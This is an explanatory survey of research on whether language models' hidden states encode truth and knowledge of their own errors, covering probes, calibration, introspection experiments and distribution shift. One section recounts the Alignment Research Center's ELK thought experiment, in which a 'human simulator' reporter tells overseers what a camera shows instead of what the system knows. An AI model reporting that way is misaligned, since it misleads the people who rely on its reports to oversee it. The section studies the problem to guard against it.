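In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported, in "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying", that a model's internal state can be used to tell true statements from false ones. They collected 6,084 statements on six subjects, such as animals, cities and chemical elements, then fitted probes on five subjects and tested them on the sixth, with good accuracy. These were small neural networks, not linear probes. The same year, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that truth has a linear structure in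 several model families, and that a direction fitted on one kind of fact works on others.

Collin Burns and colleagues had already tried to do without labels in 2022. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, takes pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". It looks for a probe whose two probabilities, p and q, add up to about one, by minimising

(1 − p − q)² + (the smaller of p and q)².

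The probe's accuracy often exceeded 80%, slightly better than the models' own answers. The second term in its loss prevents it from answering 50% to everything, but this penalty is not a proper scoring rule. The penalty is 0.16 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 but only 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01, so the method pushes every probability towards 0 or 1 regardless of the evidence.

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann tested both approaches on a larger model, LLaMA 30B. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes and applied them to negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of six probes did worse than chance. Adding one set of negated statements to the training data helped little with another set. Contrast-Consistent Search was only 50% to 57% accurate on simple statements and their negations, and 50% is the lowest possible score. Some of its probes had apparently learned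 to detect the word "not".

Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered a more hopeful explanation in 2024. They proposed that models represent truth along one direction, and that a second direction follows truth in ordinary statements but reverses in negated ones. In a simplified version, the hidden states would have these two coordinates:

| Statement | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
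| Ordinary, true | +1 | +1 |
| Ordinary, false | −1 | −1 |
| Negated, true | +1 | −1 |
| Negated, false | −1 | +1 |

When a probe is fitted only on ordinary statements, nothing in the training data favors one direction over the other. If the probe puts more weight on the second direction, it will score every true negated statement as false and every false one as true. Under this explanation, the model does represent truth, but the training set was too narrow for the probe to isolate it.

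### Four things a probe might detect

A linear probe can learn any property that matches its training labels, and truth is only one candidate. The probe may instead detect whether people would call the claim true, how often the subject appeared in the model's training data, or whether the model retrieved an answer strongly linked to the subject rather than guessing. These properties would produce different probe scores in unusual cases.

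| What the probe detects | A myth most people believe | "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" | A wrong guess about a famous person | A lucky guess about an unknown person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Low | Low | Low | High |
| What people would say | High | Low | Low | High, once they check |
| Familiarity | High | High | High | Low |
| Recall | High | High | Low | Low |

Obama was born in Honolulu, but a lot of text mentions him together with Chicago. A model could rely on that association and wrongly give Chicago as his birthplace.

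Unlabelled methods such as Contrast-Consistent Search have the same problem. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that "true and commonly believed" passes the same test as "true", because the probability that a claim is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it isn't, is also one.

### The human simulator

When people supply the labels, truth is especially hard to separate from what people would say. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, illustrates this in *ELK prize results* with a thought experiment about "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a system to report information it holds internally. One program predicts what will happen to a diamond on a pedestal in front of a camera. A second program, the reporter, answers questions using the first program's internal state, and a linear probe is a very simple reporter.

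Training the reporter by marking its answers could produce either of two programs. A direct translator reports what the internal state implies about the room. A human simulator reports what a person watching the camera would believe. Suppose a thief takes the diamond after hacking the camera to show it still in place. When asked whether the diamond is on the pedestal, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

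Training on human labels can't favour the direct translator over the human simulator. If people judge the room correctly in all 1,000 training cases, both reporters match every label. If a hacked camera fools people in 10 of those cases, the human simulator still matches all 1,000 labels. The direct translator matches only 990, so training penalises it for its correct answers in the other 10.

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals for solving this problem. One was to reward reporters whose answers differ between situations that look identical on camera. But a reporter could earn that reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the pictures.

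With language models, researchers can label statements only by what people know or can look up. Questions about popular myths can separate truth from common opinion, because the researchers who write the questions know better than the public, but not from what the researchers themselves believe. An internal estimate of what a well-informed writer would say would also clearly help a model trained to predict text.

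### From one kind of question to another

If hidden states contained a single general signal for truth, a probe fitted on one task should work on others. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested this with four models and ten sets of questions. They fitted probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. The probes worked best on the hidden state at the end of the exact answer, such as the end of "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". The table shows AUROC for one of the models, Mistral-7B-Instruct. WinoBias tests whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to.

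| Score | TriviaQA | WinoBias | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score from the model's output | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

These probes did much worse on tasks they weren't fitted on. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, but they rarely beat a simple score based on the token probabilities of the answer. The test was lenient because Orgad and colleagues counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, in case the signal had reversed. Probes did carry over between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness and no universal one.

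Other transfer results are also mixed. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) partly confirmed the earlier findings on true and false statements, but had difficulty extending them to model-generated text. Haller and colleagues (2025) found that even a rewording or a typo can make a probe less reliable.

Probes may transfer poorly because of how the data is labeled. If correct answers in one dataset happen to be shorter, a probe can learn to detect length. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) removes such shortcuts by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and using the probe to classify whether that word fits. Half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones get "True", and the rest get "False". Neither the answer's length nor the added word then predicts the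 label by itself.

Small neural networks used as probes were fitted on TriviaQA in three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. On two other sets of factual questions, their AUROC was 0.68 to 0.74 and 0.57 to 0.68. They beat conventional probes in five of six comparisons, so shortcuts in the labels probably explain part of the earlier failure. But the two kinds of probe also used hidden states from different tokens, and an AUROC of 0.57 is not much better than guessing.

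Linear probes mostly did worse in this study, and Bhandari and colleagues infer that a single direction misses part of the signal. Their design may exaggerate the difference. Suppose a hidden state contains one number c for whether the answer is correct and another number t for whether the added word is "True", each 0 or 1. A linear probe with score w₁c + w₂t + b must be positive when c and t match and negative when they differ. The two scores for matching values add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the two scores for differing values. No weights can work, because that sum would have to be both positive and negative. A linear probe can therefore succeed here only if the model has already combined the two numbers, even when correctness itself is represented along a single direction.

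### Hidden knowledge

Some studies suggest that hidden states contain correct answers the model doesn't give. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose among them. Accuracy rose by as much as 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of question, including those where the model was usually wrong and only occasionally right.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) turned this into a formal test. They used about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct answer if it hadn't appeared, and measured how often a score ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. This is close to an AUROC within a single question. Their example question is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. The scores come from Gemma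 2 9B.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

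The probe ranks every pair correctly, although the model would answer "BMW" about three times in four. But the probe's scores are poor estimates of probability. It gives "Volvo", which is correct, only 8%.

The probe outperformed every output-based score in each of the three main models. Its relative advantage was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama, an average of 40%. A 40% advantage would mean, for example, ranking 70% of pairs correctly instead of 50%. A smaller test on the larger Qwen3-32B found a 12.5% advantage. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

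Familiarity with the subject can't explain this, because every comparison is between answers to the same question. Gekhman and colleagues also kept the people and things in the training questions out of the test questions, so the probe couldn't have learned the facts from its labels. But the model may have a stronger internal link between "B58" and "Volvo Buses" than its output shows, in which case the probe would be detecting that link.

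*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports a similar advantage for numbers. Linear models fitted on hidden states with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics.

More knowledge looks hidden when researchers use a weaker measure of the output. In the tests by Gekhman and colleagues, P(True) beat the other output-based scores in every setting. Llama's gap was 14% when measured against P(True), but considerably larger when measured against the probability of generating each answer.

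*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much hidden states add to output-based scores. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states raised AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether certain identifiers exist, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, but the output-based scores were already nearly perfect there. Hidden states seem to carry some extra information about correctness, but how much they add depends on the task and on how good the output-based scores are.

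### Predicting success from the question

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues took the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model wrote anything. They fitted a direction on trivia questions for each of six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then applied it to questions on other subjects.

| Test questions | Example | AUROC, lowest to highest of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (same kind as training) | The collective name of the four holy books of Hinduism | 0.73–0.83 |
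| Cities | The country in which Hungerford lies | 0.73–0.88 |
| Notable people | The year Thabo Mbeki was born | 0.68–0.83 |
| Simple arithmetic | 5 plus 2 | 0.78–0.86 |
| Olympic medals | The winner of the men's team gymnastics in 1948 | 0.59–0.77 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics in words | 0.50–0.60 |

The direction transferred well to most factual questions but was nearly useless on GSM8K. Outside trivia, it usually outperformed a classifier given only the question's text, so it wasn't just detecting the topic.

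For Mistral 7B, the correct answers with the highest scores were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. A wrong answer about A. A. Milne, who wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh*, also had a high score. Questions to which models replied "I don't know" clustered at the low end. The scores seem to reflect familiarity or an expectation of successful recall. They can't reflect a judgement about the answer, because the model hasn't written it yet.

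The strength of such signals varies a good deal between models. Kazei compared probes on the question's last token with the best predictions available from the question's wording, topic and expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B, on Kazei's own 784 questions, the hidden state added at most about 3 percentage points of accuracy, which was within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, on two public sets of factual questions, it added 21 to 25 points, and most of that gain remained when Kazei fitted the probe on one set and tested it on another. Post-training may explain the difference. Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions that it tended to answer confidently and wrongly, and the reports on the other two model families Kazei tested describe no such step.

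### Recall or truth?

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated recall from truth most directly. They gave LLaMA-3-8B 12,293 sentences to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer, and measured how much the output probabilities changed. A large change means the answer depended heavily on what the model associates with the subject.

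Cheang and colleagues called a wrong answer "associated" if it depended on the subject more than the average correct answer did, and "unassociated" otherwise. For example, "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace would be an associated error, while an invented birthplace for someone the model has no information about would be an unassociated one. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. They then tested how well various scores separated each kind of error from correct answers.

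| Score | LLaMA: unassociated errors | LLaMA: associated errors | Mistral: unassociated errors | Mistral: associated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Answer's token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

Measured by AUROC, probes easily detected answers that the model had more or less made up, but were poor at detecting "associated errors", which are wrong answers it had retrieved in the same way as correct ones. The network's internal states were much alike for associated errors and correct answers. Associated errors were most common for famous subjects, where they made up 14% of all answers, compared with 1% for the most obscure subjects.

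A probe that detected only recall could still score well. Suppose it perfectly separated LLaMA's 7,381 unassociated errors from the other 4,912 answers, but couldn't tell correct answers from associated errors. Of those 4,912 answers, 3,506 (71%) are correct and 1,406 are associated errors. If the probe's two confidence levels were set from the labels, at 71% and 0%, its calibration error across all the answers would be zero. Its AUROC would be (7,381 + ½ × 1,406) ÷ 8,787, or 0.92. Yet it would give "Chicago" the same confidence as "Honolulu". On questions chosen because the famous association is misleading, its confidence would still be 71% even though the model was nearly always wrong.

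For factual questions, recall fits the evidence best. It explains why the probes did poorly on associated errors and why famous people scored high in the question-only study. Familiarity explains only some of the results, because the last-token probe detected unassociated errors better than page views did, and Gekhman and colleagues' probe could rank different answers about the same subject. Recall can't explain all of them either, since the probes still separated associated errors from correct answers better than chance. The remaining signal might reflect truth, or just finer differences in how strongly the model links an answer to its subject.

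Resolving a pronoun or solving a mathematics problem also has little to do with recalling facts, and Orgad and colleagues' probes reached an AUROC of 0.92 on those tasks. The tasks seem to have their own signals, which counts against a single truth direction shared by all tasks. None of these experiments separates truth from what well-informed people would say, because the labels come from answer keys and databases that people compiled.

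## Can an outsider predict a model's errors as well as the model can?

A probe on a model's hidden states can often predict whether the model will answer correctly before it has written anything. This doesn't by itself show that the model has some sense of what it knows, because an outsider may be able to predict its errors just as well. A teacher who has marked a pupil's homework all year can predict which exam questions the pupil will get wrong without seeing into the pupil's mind. If an outside system predicts a model's errors as well as the model's own states do, the calibration could come from features of the question that any reader can see rather than from the model's assessment of its own knowledge.

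Privileged self-knowledge is information about a model's own correctness that no outside observer can obtain. Researchers test for it by comparing two predictors of the model's correctness, one that uses the model's own judgement or hidden states and one that doesn't.

### Clues in the question

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes several clues that require no knowledge of the model's internal state. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a predictor only has to recognise the question's subject, as forecaster B did. The format is another clue, since a model that guesses will get about half of all two-option questions right but almost no open-ended ones. A predictor can also exploit faulty answer keys. If the key lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, other correct answers are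 marked wrong, and a predictor can learn that answers to this kind of question tend to be marked wrong.

Nobody can list every such clue, so Seo and colleagues estimated their combined effect. They passed each question through a sentence encoder, a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. The encoder had 22.7 million parameters, about 350 times fewer than LLaMA-3-8B, so it could store few facts. They trained one small network to predict LLaMA's errors from the encoder's numbers and another to predict them from LLaMA's hidden states. The difference between the two networks' AUROCs is their estimate of LLaMA's awareness of its own knowledge.

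| Test questions | From the encoder | From LLaMA's hidden states | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (short facts) | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, subjects absent from training | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Explain (long answers) | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain, subjects absent from training | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

On ParaRel, the encoder did nearly as well as LLaMA's own hidden states. Its AUROC fell to 0.576 on new subjects, so most of its success came from recognising the subject. The hidden states also did worse on new subjects, but they kept more of their predictive power. On the long-answer questions, the gap between the encoder and the hidden states shrank instead.

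The subtraction is only a rough guide, because AUROCs aren't additive. Suppose a question's text and a model's hidden states both show how famous the subject is, and each predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.80 from that alone. The difference is zero, although the hidden states predict errors well on their own. Subtracting therefore measures what the hidden states add to the text, which may be much less than the information about errors they contain. A better encoder might also leave a smaller difference.

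### Models that predict each other

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) used a much more capable outsider in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They trained two models of similar size, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict from an MMLU exam question alone whether a given model would answer it correctly. In one comparison, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy.

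This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Llama's accuracy on MMLU was 78.3%, so a predictor that always predicted "correct" would have done about as well as either model. A predictor's accuracy also depends only on whether each forecast falls on the right side of 50%, so two predictors can have the same accuracy even if one ranks the questions much better.

When the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it gets 83.5% of MMLU questions right. Knowing the subject seems to help more than having written the answer.

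They then built one predictor for many models by training Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, on the records of eight models, including itself. Each training example contained a question, the name of the model that answered it, the full response, and whether the response was correct. The table compares this shared predictor with other ways of judging the same answers.

| Answers by | Alternative predictor | ECE | AUROC | Shared predictor: ECE | Shared predictor: AUROC |
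|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Qwen3-8B trained on this model's record | 0.017 | 0.857 | 0.023 | 0.890 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | Qwen3-8B trained on this model's record | 0.037 | 0.811 | 0.029 | 0.865 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B trained on its own record | 0.035 | 0.835 | 0.021 | 0.867 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | Its own P(True), with no extra training | 0.200 | 0.584 | 0.025 | 0.849 |

The third row is the most relevant to privileged self-knowledge. Qwen3-8B predicted its own errors better after training on eight models' records than after training on only its own. However, the eight-model version had about eight times as many training examples, so the extra data may explain part of its lead. The last row compares a trained predictor with an untrained one, so it is evidence of how much training helps rather than of Llama's self-knowledge.

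The shared predictor also worked on models it wasn't trained on. Its ECE was 0.017 and its AUROC 0.876 for Phi-3-mini, and they were 0.029 and 0.877 for Qwen3-32B. When Xiao and colleagues tested it on new questions, drawn from trivia, it still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.896, but its ECE rose to 0.105. Recalibrating it on 5% of the new data lowered the ECE to 0.031.

### Where models disagree

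Models tend to find the same questions difficult, and this could hide privileged self-knowledge. Suppose an outsider and the model it is predicting are either both right or both wrong on 800 of 1,000 questions. If the outsider knew which questions it would get right itself, it could predict the model's results with 80% accuracy by assuming they match its own, without any information about the model.

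*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to deal with this. The researchers used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each question, they recorded every model's hidden states at the last token, before any answer. They fitted linear probes to predict whether one model's answer was correct. Some probes used that model's own states, and others used the states of the other two models or of a separate text encoder.

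They fitted the probes on all kinds of questions but also tested them separately on the questions where the model and the outsider had opposite results. Fitting them only on those questions would have invalidated the test, because one model is right exactly when the other is wrong. A probe could have learned to predict the outsider's own success and reverse that prediction.

The table shows how far the model's own states beat the best outsider, in AUROC, with the range across the three models.

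| Questions | How often models agree | Edge on all questions | Edge where models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka (facts) | 77% | −0.005 to 0.017 | 0.016 to 0.032 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 80% | −0.010 to 0.018 | 0.015 to 0.034 |
| HotpotQA (facts) | 83% | −0.012 to 0.021 | 0.015 to 0.025 |
| MATH | 72% | −0.006 to 0 | −0.011 to −0.004 |
| GSM1K (school mathematics) | 82% | −0.025 to −0.011 | −0.060 to 0.012 |

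On the full sets of factual questions, Gemma was the only model whose own states predicted its errors clearly better than outsiders did, and its states were usually also the best at predicting the other models' errors. On questions where the models disagreed, each model's own states predicted its errors better than any outsider did in all three factual sets. On mathematics, the models' own states had no consistent advantage.

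Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual edge as about 5%, meaning that the model's own states close about 5% of the gap between the outsider's AUROC and a perfect score of 1. For Gemma on TriviaQA, an edge of 0.034 closes 6.8% of that gap, so the outsider must have had an AUROC of about 0.50 and Gemma's own states about 0.53. By the same arithmetic, the own-state probes scored between about 0.50 and 0.57 across the nine factual comparisons. These figures are averages over the layers, and the best single layers did somewhat better. Still, the probes were not much better than guessing on the questions where privileged self-knowledge would matter most.

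The test also puts the outsider at a disadvantage. If its hidden states indicate that it will answer correctly itself, that signal is misleading on every question where the two models disagree. This probably exaggerates the model's advantage in predicting its own errors, but it can't account for all of it. If every model's hidden states reflected only how hard a question is for models in general, neither probe should have had a consistent advantage.

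The advantage is near zero in the early layers and grows from about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network. Ashuach and colleagues think it arises because models retrieve facts from memory differently, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on the problem itself. That fits the evidence that probes on factual questions largely detect recall. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, also had a small advantage on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but not on Mintaka.

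The small differences that Kadavath and colleagues found between two models' estimates of their own success also suggest that models have some privileged information about their factual recall, but not much.

### What models report about their own abilities

A hidden state may contain information that the model doesn't use when asked about its abilities. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) studied what models report about their own abilities. They asked 20 models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, whether they could answer each question, and accepted only yes or no. The questions came from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. They use "calibration" to mean discrimination.

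On factual questions, most models seemed to share one scale of difficulty and to differ mainly in how readily they said yes. Suppose a bold model says yes to 80 of 100 questions and a cautious one says yes to 40. If they share a scale, the cautious model's 40 will all be among the bold model's 80. Moran and Whiting used a statistical method that allows for these differences in boldness. On SQuAD, a set of general-knowledge questions, a single scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence.

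That scale only loosely matched how hard the questions were for the models. The correlation was 0.59 across all of SQuAD, but 0.23 on questions where the models' results and confidence were both mixed. Much of the overall correlation came from questions that nearly every model got right or nearly every model got wrong.

They also compared models in pairs. Suppose Claude predicts that it can answer a question and Gemini predicts that it can't. If these predictions reflect each model's own strengths, Claude should do better than Gemini on such questions. Differences in prediction were only very weakly related to differences in performance, with a rank correlation of 0.037 on SQuAD, where 1 would be a perfect match. When they compared only models of similar overall accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except one set of mathematics problems.

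The exception arose because models trained to reason, when asked whether they could solve a problem, often solved it first and based their reply on the result. This is a sensible way to produce a confidence score, but Moran and Whiting were looking for the ability to assess one's knowledge without using it.

Finally, they compared one representative model's confidence with simple alternatives. For each question, they asked the model 20 times whether it could answer and used the share of yes replies as its confidence. The consensus score was the share of all models that said yes. The other scores came from a logistic regression on surface features, such as the length of the text and the number of words like "maybe", "because", "wait" and "stuck". All figures in the table are AUROCs.

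| Benchmark | Model | Its own confidence | Consensus of models | Features of the question | Features of the question and the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.662 | 0.788 |
| MathBench | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.634 | 0.703 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.635 | 0.706 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.543 | 0.539 |
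| OmniMath | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.564 | 0.619 |
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.502 | 0.683 |

The regression in the last column beat the model's own confidence on three of the six benchmarks. But it uses what the model wrote while considering whether it could answer, so it isn't purely an outsider. Given only the question, the regression did clearly better than the model's own confidence only on LegalBench, and slightly better on MathBench and MMLU-Pro. The consensus of other models was more impressive. It beat or nearly matched the model's own confidence on every benchmark, so it was generally a better guide to what the model could do.

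One model per benchmark is a small sample, and the choice of model matters. On SQuAD, the full regression predicted errors less well than GPT-4o's confidence did, but better than Claude 3 Haiku's, by 0.657 to 0.622. A yes-or-no question also misses finer degrees of confidence, although asking it 20 times recovers some of that detail.

### Experiments on introspection

Other experiments have found stronger signs of self-knowledge, mostly about how a model will behave rather than whether it will be correct. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of their responses to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character. They trained one model on examples of its own behaviour and a second model on those same examples, then tested both on new kinds of prompts.

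Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Greater general ability can't explain both results, because each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap.

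Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's responses, without retraining it to predict itself. The model then predicted its new behaviour with 35.4% accuracy and its old behaviour with 21.7%. They suggest that the model internally works out what it would answer, then uses that answer to make its prediction. That would explain why its predictions failed when they depended on a long response, such as when it had to predict the main character's name in a story it would write. The advantage of self-prediction also disappeared when the task was to predict whether Llama would change its answer after a hint or a challenge, where Llama scored 74.5% and GPT-4o 76.5%.

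Predicting what a model will answer is different from predicting whether the answer will be correct. A model might predict that it will name Sydney as Australia's capital without any indication that Sydney is wrong. Binder and colleagues note that correctness depends on facts the model can't access directly, whereas the properties they tested depend only on the model's own output.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested whether models act on their confidence. In its Delegate Game, a model tries to maximise its team's score by either answering each question or passing it to a teammate whose past results it has seen. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should delegate the questions it would get wrong.

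Many of the models did this to some extent. But after Ackerman removed the effect of surface features such as topic and length, the correlation between a model's correctness and its decision to answer never exceeded 0.3. The correlation was higher, nearly 0.5 for the best model, when he measured the spread of the model's token probabilities over the options instead of its correctness. The models may therefore have been using an internal signal that was only a fair guide to correctness.

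Surface features often predicted the decisions at least as well, and models sometimes misused them. Several models passed on questions with numerical answers more often than on other questions, although they were better than average at those with numerical answers. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better partner would have scored alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the four question sets.

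In one of several criticisms of these results, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model may predict itself better than another model can simply because the two were trained on different data or learn differently. A near-copy might predict the first model just as well without access to that model's states.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection. The task must require information that isn't in the input, and the model must represent its own internal states as such, instead of merely using them. They accept that the experiment by Binder and colleagues meets the first condition. But a model that simulates its own answer is repeating its ordinary computation, which doesn't require it to represent its states.

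Some other experiments don't meet even the first condition. In one, experimenters sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's hidden states, then asked the model to predict the group for new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did as well or better using only the numbers that represent the words at the network's input, so success on this task need not mean that the model can read its own states. When they used groups with no connection to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always choosing the larger group.

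A model may be able to report an internal state accurately without any general ability to inspect its own computation. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's hidden states while it read one of nine sentences, then asked it which sentence they had altered. The trained 32-billion-parameter base model answered correctly 89.6% of the time. But in the same network before any training, a linear probe identified the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. The network's structure alone carries some trace of the change forward, which a model can use to report it.

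Part of the disagreement is over what counts as metacognition, the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found no agreed definition. A model that gives useful confidence scores by simulating its answer meets some definitions but not others. This weaker kind of self-knowledge would be enough for calibration.

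### Outsiders that know less

The outsider is often a language model too, so its success doesn't show that a system can predict errors without understanding. If judging an answer requires understanding it, Xiao and colleagues may only have moved the understanding from the answering model to the judging model.

Their own results partly support this objection. The shared predictor was 7 percentage points more accurate when given the chosen option as well as the question. They attribute the gain to its subject knowledge, which helps it recognise wrong answers. Adding the full response improved accuracy further, so the wording mattered too. But Xiao and colleagues also found that predictions from the question alone were useful. With no answer to judge, the predictor could use only what it had learned about which questions models get right.

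Simpler predictors are a better test. Ashuach and colleagues reduced the questions to their names and nouns, then fitted probes on the model's hidden states for these shortened questions. On the factual sets, the probes kept between 54% and 75% of the original probes' advantage over guessing. On school mathematics they kept none, presumably because the names and nouns in a problem don't show how many steps it takes. This is evidence that much of the signal on factual questions comes from familiar names, although the probes still depended on the language model to process them.

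An outsider can predict some of a model's errors by counting past ones, without using a language model. Cheang and colleagues grouped questions by how many people visit the subject's Wikipedia page. LLaMA-3-8B answered 5% correctly in the least popular group and 52% in the most popular. Suppose someone takes 100 questions from each of these groups and uses the group's past accuracy as the confidence score for each answer. If the rates hold, the scores are perfectly calibrated, and the 57 correct and 143 wrong answers form 8,151 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher score in 52 × 95 = 4,940 pairs, and the scores tie in 5 × 95 + 52 × 48 = 2,971. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (4,940 + 1,485.5) ÷ 8,151, or about 0.79.

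Leaving out the middle group makes the task easier than usual, but the result is still striking for a predictor that never reads the question. Page views are a reasonable stand-in for how often a subject appears in training text. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counted mentions of people, places and other things in a model's training data and found that they correlated strongly with Wikipedia popularity.

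This predictor can't separate the 52 correct answers about popular subjects from the 48 wrong ones, because they all have the same score. It may also work less well on newer models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) asked models for facts about subjects ranging from obscure to well known, measured by how much the database Wikidata records about them. About 76% of GPT-5.4's claims about the least known group were correct, compared with 79% for the best known, although the model gave many more of the recorded facts about well-known subjects. For DeepSeek V3.2, the share of correct claims rose from 51% to 63%, so popularity was a better guide to its errors.

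A predictor based on popularity can also beat a model's own confidence when the model picks famous names too often. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions. Their average confidence stayed between 54% and 59% regardless of how popular the chosen option was, but their accuracy was 45% when they chose an obscure option and 3% when they chose a very popular one. With 100 answers of each kind, a predictor using only the option's popularity and these accuracy rates would again be calibrated, with an AUROC of about 0.79.

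But popularity predicts errors on these questions, whereas it predicted correct answers in the data from Cheang and colleagues. A predictor that scored popular names higher would have an AUROC of about 0.21 here, far worse than guessing. Nobody can tell from the popularity count alone which pattern holds, so anyone using it needs marked answers to the new kind of question.

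## What happens to confidence when the questions or their wording change?

A confidence score based on popularity can work on one set of questions and mislead on another. More sophisticated scores can fail similarly, because developers fit and test them on one set of questions and people then use them on questions that differ in subject, difficulty or wording. Statisticians call such a difference distribution shift.

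Changing the questions or their wording is also a way to look for understanding. Someone who understands a claim should recognise it in other words, while a confidence score that depends on familiar phrases should become unreliable when those phrases change.

### The arithmetic of shift

In the earlier example, the model gets 90% of science questions and 40% of history questions right. Forecaster A always predicts a 65% chance that the model is right, while forecaster B predicts 90% for science questions and 40% for history questions.

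Suppose people now ask 50 science questions and 150 history questions. The model gets 45 + 60 = 105 of the 200 right, or 52.5%. B is still calibrated, but A's 65% is now 12.5 points too high. If the history questions also get harder and accuracy on them falls to 20%, B's 40% confidence in history answers is twice what it should be.

| Questions | Accuracy | A's ECE | B's ECE | B's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
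| 100 science, 100 history | 65% | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 50 science, 150 history | 52.5% | 0.125 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 50 science, 150 harder history | 37.5% | 0.275 | 0.15 | 0.78 |

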